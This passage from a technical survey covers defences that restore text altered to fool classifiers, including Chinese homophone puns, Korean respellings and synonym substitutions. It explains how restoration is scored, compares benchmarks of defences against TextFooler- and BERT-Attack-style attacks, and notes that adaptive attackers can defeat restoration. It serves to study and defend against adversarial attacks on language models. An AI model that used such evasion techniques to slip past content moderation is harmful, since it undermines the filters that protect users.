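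MESH doesn't produce repaired text. A restoration system could use MESH's pronunciation program to look up words that sound like the disguised one, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

### What each script preserves

The three scripts leave different evidence when a writer disguises a word by its sound:

| Script | Example | What remains visible | How to get from form to sound |
|---|---|---|---|
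| Chinese | 焦虑 → 蕉绿 | Sometimes a component, such as 焦 in 蕉 | Look up each character |
| Korean | 할아버지 → 하라버지 | Most of the letters | Apply fairly regular rules |
| English | "caught" → "cort" | Some of the letters | Apply rules with many exceptions |

In the Korean example, the only changes are that a silent ㅇ has disappeared and ㄹ has moved to the next block. The two spellings are almost identical if a program compares letters, but two of the four blocks differ if it treats each block as a unit, like a Chinese character. How a program represents the text can therefore matter as much as the script.

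The Chinese characters 绿 and 虑 are both pronounced lǜ. A reader who knows this connects them at once, while a program needs a pronunciation table or has to learn the sounds from other text. English respellings vary more in how much of the original spelling they keep. "Krazy" keeps most of "crazy", while "cort" keeps only two letters of "caught".

Kim and colleagues argue that disguises based on sound may work especially well in Korean, because its script follows pronunciation closely and readers can easily infer the original. They tested only Korean and warn that the same may not hold for other scripts. Chinese puns such as 蕉绿 are popular, which shows that readers can also decode such disguises in a script that doesn't spell out sounds.

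The two Korean studies disagree about whether writers can replace Hangul letters with similar-looking characters from other scripts. Kim and colleagues say they can't, because the computer encoding doesn't support it. But Lee and colleagues give the example of 야구 ("baseball") written as OF구, where the writer breaks up the block 야 and imitates its two parts with the Latin letters O and F. As with other look-alikes, the defence has to decide which symbols belong together and whether they were meant as letters.

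These results don't show which language is hardest to restore. The HomoP-CN scores count exact words, the KOTOX scores measure sentence overlap on text with several disguises, and the MESH scores measure classification. The studies also used different models and rates of change. The human results aren't comparable either, because the Chinese students restored familiar idioms and the Korean speakers restored whole sentences.

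The script also matters much less when an attacker uses synonyms, because in all three languages a synonym usually differs from the original word in both spelling and sound.

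## Testing a restoration defence

Researchers score restoration in several ways, and the same repair can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Results also depend on how many test sentences are altered, what limits the attacker faces, and whether the attacker can adapt to the defence.

### One sentence, several scores

*Breaking the Cloak!* lists a mistake by C²TU that shows how far the measures can disagree. The writer of a post said the silent treatment is equally bad for men and women, and objected to the emphasis on its use against 女生 (nü3 sheng1, "girls"). A program disguised this word as 女省. The character 省 can be read as *sheng* or *xing*, and C²TU changed the word to 女性 (nü3 xing4, "women").

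The post has 39 characters, counting punctuation, and the program altered one of them.

| Measure | Disguised post (女省) | Repaired post (女性) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters detected | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Altered characters corrected | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Sentence counts as detected | No | Yes |
| Sentence counts as corrected | No | No |
| Characters matching the original | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| chrF | 90.2 | 90.2 |
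| BERTScore (illustrative) | 98.2 | 99.2 |

A defence passes the detection test if it changes every altered character and no others. It passes the correction test if it also replaces them with the right characters. The repaired post therefore passes detection but fails correction, although "women" is close to what the writer meant.

A classifier would probably give the repaired post the same label as the original. If that label is correct, the post counts as a success in accuracy under attack, the share of texts a classifier still labels correctly when someone attacks it. Neither this measure nor RAPID's repair accuracy of up to 99.9% measures whether the original wording was restored.

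chrF compares all the runs of one to six neighbouring characters in the two texts. In this post, 38 of the 39 single characters match, 36 of the 38 pairs, and so on down to 28 of the 34 runs of six. The score is the average of the six match rates, 90.2%. The repair doesn't raise it, because chrF treats 省 and 性 as equally wrong. The same mistake in the last character of the post would give a chrF of 97.3%, since fewer runs would contain it.

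BERTScore uses embeddings, so a word of similar meaning can earn partial credit. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between token i of the output and token j of the original. With m tokens in the output, precision is

P = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Recall starts from the tokens of the original instead, and the final score is usually the F1 of precision and recall. For the table, suppose each unchanged character has a similarity of 1, 省 has 0.3 to its closest match, and 性 has 0.7. The repaired post then scores (38 + 0.7)/39, or 99.2%. Even a character with no similarity to anything in the original would leave the score at 97.4%. A single wrong character can reverse a writer's opinion, but it may barely lower the BERTScore of a long sentence.

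The score also depends on the model that supplies the embeddings. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, found no clearly best setting and recommended different models for English and for other languages.

Exact matching rejects some acceptable repairs, so C²TU's developers also asked three people to judge 200 sentences from ToxiCloakCN. The judges accepted 89% of the outputs from C²TU with a large language model, 84% from C²TU with BERT, and 77% from Simple-CSC. The corresponding exact-match rates on the full dataset were 81%, 74% and 64%. But the judges only decided whether any disguise remained, so they could accept a repair that damaged another word.

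### Small differences in definition

A system's score can depend on whether corrections are counted by character or by word. In an example from the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), a learner writes 一钱 for 以前 ("before") and adds an unnecessary 了 at the end of the sentence. A system corrects the word but leaves 了 in place. It has made two of the three necessary character corrections, a recall of 67%, but one of the two necessary word corrections, a recall of 50%.

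Precision also has more than one definition. Liu and colleagues divide the number of correctly repaired sentences by the number of sentences the system changed. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, a wrong repair to an altered sentence or character lowers recall but not precision. By the stricter definition, C²TU's character precision of 90% on ToxiCloakCN would be about 85%.

Per-character accuracy is even less informative. Only 2.6% of the characters in ToxiCloakCN count as altered, so a program that changed nothing would be 97.4% accurate. DeepSeek-V3 (82.6%) and GPT-4o (86.6%) both scored lower, although they restored some words and that program would restore none.

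Models that write out a whole sentence are also harder to score because they may add text. *Breaking the Cloak!* counts an altered sentence as a failure if the output and the original differ in length, even if the model only added a full stop. Zhou and colleagues were more lenient when they tested Simple-CSC. They removed extra full stops and phrases such as "The corrected sentence is:", then aligned each output with the original before comparing characters.

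### When most sentences are unaltered

Suppose a website receives 10,000 sentences, 100 of which attackers have altered. A defence repairs 80 of the 100, leaves the other 20 as they are, and wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 unaltered sentences. That makes 99 wrong changes, so only 80 of its 179 changes (45%) are right. The defence increases the number of sentences that differ from what their writers wrote from 100 to 119.

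The same defence would look excellent on a test set with 5,000 altered sentences. It would repair 4,000 and wrongly change 50, a precision of 98.8%. In general, if a share p of the sentences are altered, the defence repairs a share r of those, and it wrongly changes a share f of the rest, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With r at 80% and f at 1%, the defence repairs more sentences than it damages only if p is above f/(r + f), or about 1.2%.

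Test sets seldom resemble ordinary traffic. In most of the collections that Zhou and colleagues used, between 45% and 57% of the sentences contained errors. They also reported how often each system changed a correct sentence, a rate that doesn't depend on how many sentences contain errors. With its 13-billion-parameter model, Simple-CSC changed more than 1% of correct sentences in 12 of 13 collections. The rate was 5.7% on news and 19.2% on texts about games. At 5.7%, the website in the example would get about 564 wrong changes instead of 99.

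A single score can weight the two kinds of mistake differently. The general form of F1 is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) uses 0.5, the standard choice for grammar correction because it penalises wrong corrections. Language Weaver's software documentation, *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, gives 2 as the usual value for chrF. With 80 repairs and 99 wrong changes, the website's defence would score 49% with a β of 0.5, 57% with 1 and 69% with 2. A moderator who reads every flagged sentence may tolerate the wrong changes, but a program that silently rewrites people's messages needs much higher precision.

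### The 2021 benchmark

Accuracy under attack also depends on how much freedom the attacker has. Earlier papers had allowed different synonym lists, numbers of attempts and shares of altered words, so their results weren't comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set common limits for all the attacks they ran. (This Li is not the one behind AdvGraph or the one behind the mask-and-refill defence.)

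| What they limited | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original text | At least 0.84 | The text should keep its meaning |
| Substitutes considered per word | At most 50 | Longer lists contain more false synonyms |
| Share of words changed | At most 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDb | Too many changes make the text unlike the original |
| Queries to the classifier | At most 50 per word of text | Almost any classifier fails if an attacker can try often enough |

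An average AG News text has 44 words, which allows about 13 changes and 2,200 queries. If each query independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who used all 2,200 would succeed 89% of the time. An unlimited attack could therefore make a good defence and a poor one look equally weak.

Li and colleagues also withheld the attacker's synonym list from the defences and gave them a different one, though the two lists overlapped considerably. Under TextFooler on AG News, SAFER, which combines a classifier's answers to randomly altered copies of a text, was 46.6% accurate with the attacker's list and 31.8% with the different one. Two other defences lost 11 and 16 points from the same change. A restoration defence that takes its candidate pool from the attacker's thesaurus also has the advantage of using the attacker's list.

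The comparison covered eleven defences. These are some of the accuracies with BERT, in per cent:

| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDb, unaltered | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Altered texts added to training | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
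| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the researchers' own method, did best overall. It is a form of adversarial training that disturbs the embeddings instead of the words, and it removes the original FreeLB's tight limit on the size of these disturbances. However, RanMASK, which masks random words and combines the results, did better against BERT-Attack on AG News. On IMDb, FreeLB++ beat SAFER by only 1.4 points against BERT-Attack, although the paper describes its lead there as large under every attack.

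None of the eleven defences in the benchmark restores the text, so the benchmark doesn't rank restoration methods. It is still a model for how to limit an attacker.

### Later benchmarks

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets, including some made up of sentence pairs or commonsense questions. They used every text in the test sets, whereas Li and colleagues had attacked samples of 1,000. Their method, TTSO++, trains the classifier to be less certain of its answers, and it did best in nearly every comparison. With BERT on SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3% without lowering accuracy on unaltered sentences. The seven other defences they tested also change how the classifier learns, so this benchmark doesn't include a restoration method either.

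The attacks used for testing had hardly changed. Wang and Lin took theirs from a software library with none from after 2020. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on four attacks, all from 2019 or 2020. Testing on a sample of texts also remains common. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from 2025, used 1,000 texts from each collection.

Zhu and colleagues left out attacks on individual characters partly because spelling checkers often filter them easily. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), which describes a contest in recognising machine-written text, reports that look-alike characters were the hardest attack to handle, even though the teams had the code that made the changes. The score was 49.2% for look-alikes, 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonyms. The organisers say that look-alikes remain difficult for a model unless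 a program first converts them back, which is a simple form of restoration.

### Synonyms that are not synonyms

All these tests assume that an altered text keeps the original's meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked this for PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" can replace "recommend" because both can mean to express a good opinion. "Urge" is also a synonym of "recommend", but only in the sense of pressing for something, so it would change the meaning here.

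Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 substitutions from 4,140 altered AG News texts. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to one of its other senses. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. These mostly kept the meaning but broke the grammar.

Each text had about six substitutions. If each substitution independently had a 24% chance of keeping the meaning, about one text in 5,000 would keep it in all six places.

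Other sources of substitutes looked worse. On average, a list of 30 neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, opposites or forms of the original word. BERT's lists of 30 likely words for the same position contained an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense.

These figures probably overstate how often the substitutes change the meaning. A program chose the sense of each original word, and its mistakes would put some good substitutes in the wrong group. A word can also preserve the meaning of a sentence without being a WordNet synonym. Chiang and Lee didn't have people judge the words outside their named groups, though they cite an earlier study where human judges found that three common attacks failed to preserve meaning.

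The filters in attack programs catch few of these errors. Chiang and Lee found that a standard measure of sentence similarity rated sentences with opposites about as highly as sentences with synonyms. Li and colleagues used the same measure, so their limit of 0.84 can't guarantee that the meaning survives. A grammar checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form.

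If the substitution has lost the original meaning, more than one original may be plausible. In "The landlord hastily returned our deposit", "hastily" could have replaced "promptly", "quickly" or "speedily", or it could be the writer's own word. An exact-match test accepts only one of these. In a label test, the recorded label may no longer fit the altered text, and a defence that interprets the new wording literally then loses points.

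A defence can sometimes restore a text even when readers can no longer tell what it originally meant. FGWS, for example, turned "impertinent" back into "smart". To identify such cases, testers could first ask people to restore the altered texts, then report the defence's score separately for the texts that people could restore.

### Stored attacks and adaptive attackers

The easier way to test a defence is to replay stored attacks. Researchers attack the undefended classifier, save the altered texts, and run each defence on them. All the defences then face the same texts, but the attacker can't adapt to any defence. An adaptive attacker can query the defence and the classifier together, and choose changes that survive the repair. Ma and colleagues' consistency ratio tests for memorisation by measuring whether a model that restores a known pun also restores new spellings of it, but it doesn't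 replace testing against an adaptive attacker.

Restoration defences have usually given some protection against adaptive attackers, but often much less than against stored attacks. TextShield (2020) and FGWS did much worse once the attacker could query them, and a Chinese spelling corrector stopped hardly any adaptive attacks. These results all concern labels, so they don't show how many of the original words were restored.

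A failed adaptive attack is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack program may have been unsuited to the defence. Many programs rely on small changes in the classifier's confidence. When Li and colleagues had SAFER count votes instead of averaging raw scores, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. They attribute much of the increase to the program receiving less guidance, and recommend averaging the scores when comparing defences. Wang and Lin describe a similar "illusion of robustness" in overconfident classifiers, whose confidence barely moves when a word changes.

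Certified defences avoid this problem because their guarantee covers every attacker within a stated limit. In *MaskPure* (2024), the limit is a number of changed tokens, d, and the guarantee holds with high probability. For a restoration system R, the equivalent would be

R(x′) = x for every x′ within d changes of x

No system can meet this condition for every original. 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") sound the same, and an attacker can turn one into the other by changing a single character. If a sentence makes sense with either word, a text containing 权力 could be the original or an altered version of the sentence with 权利. R can return only one of these two possible originals, but a classifier can still classify both correctly if they share a label.
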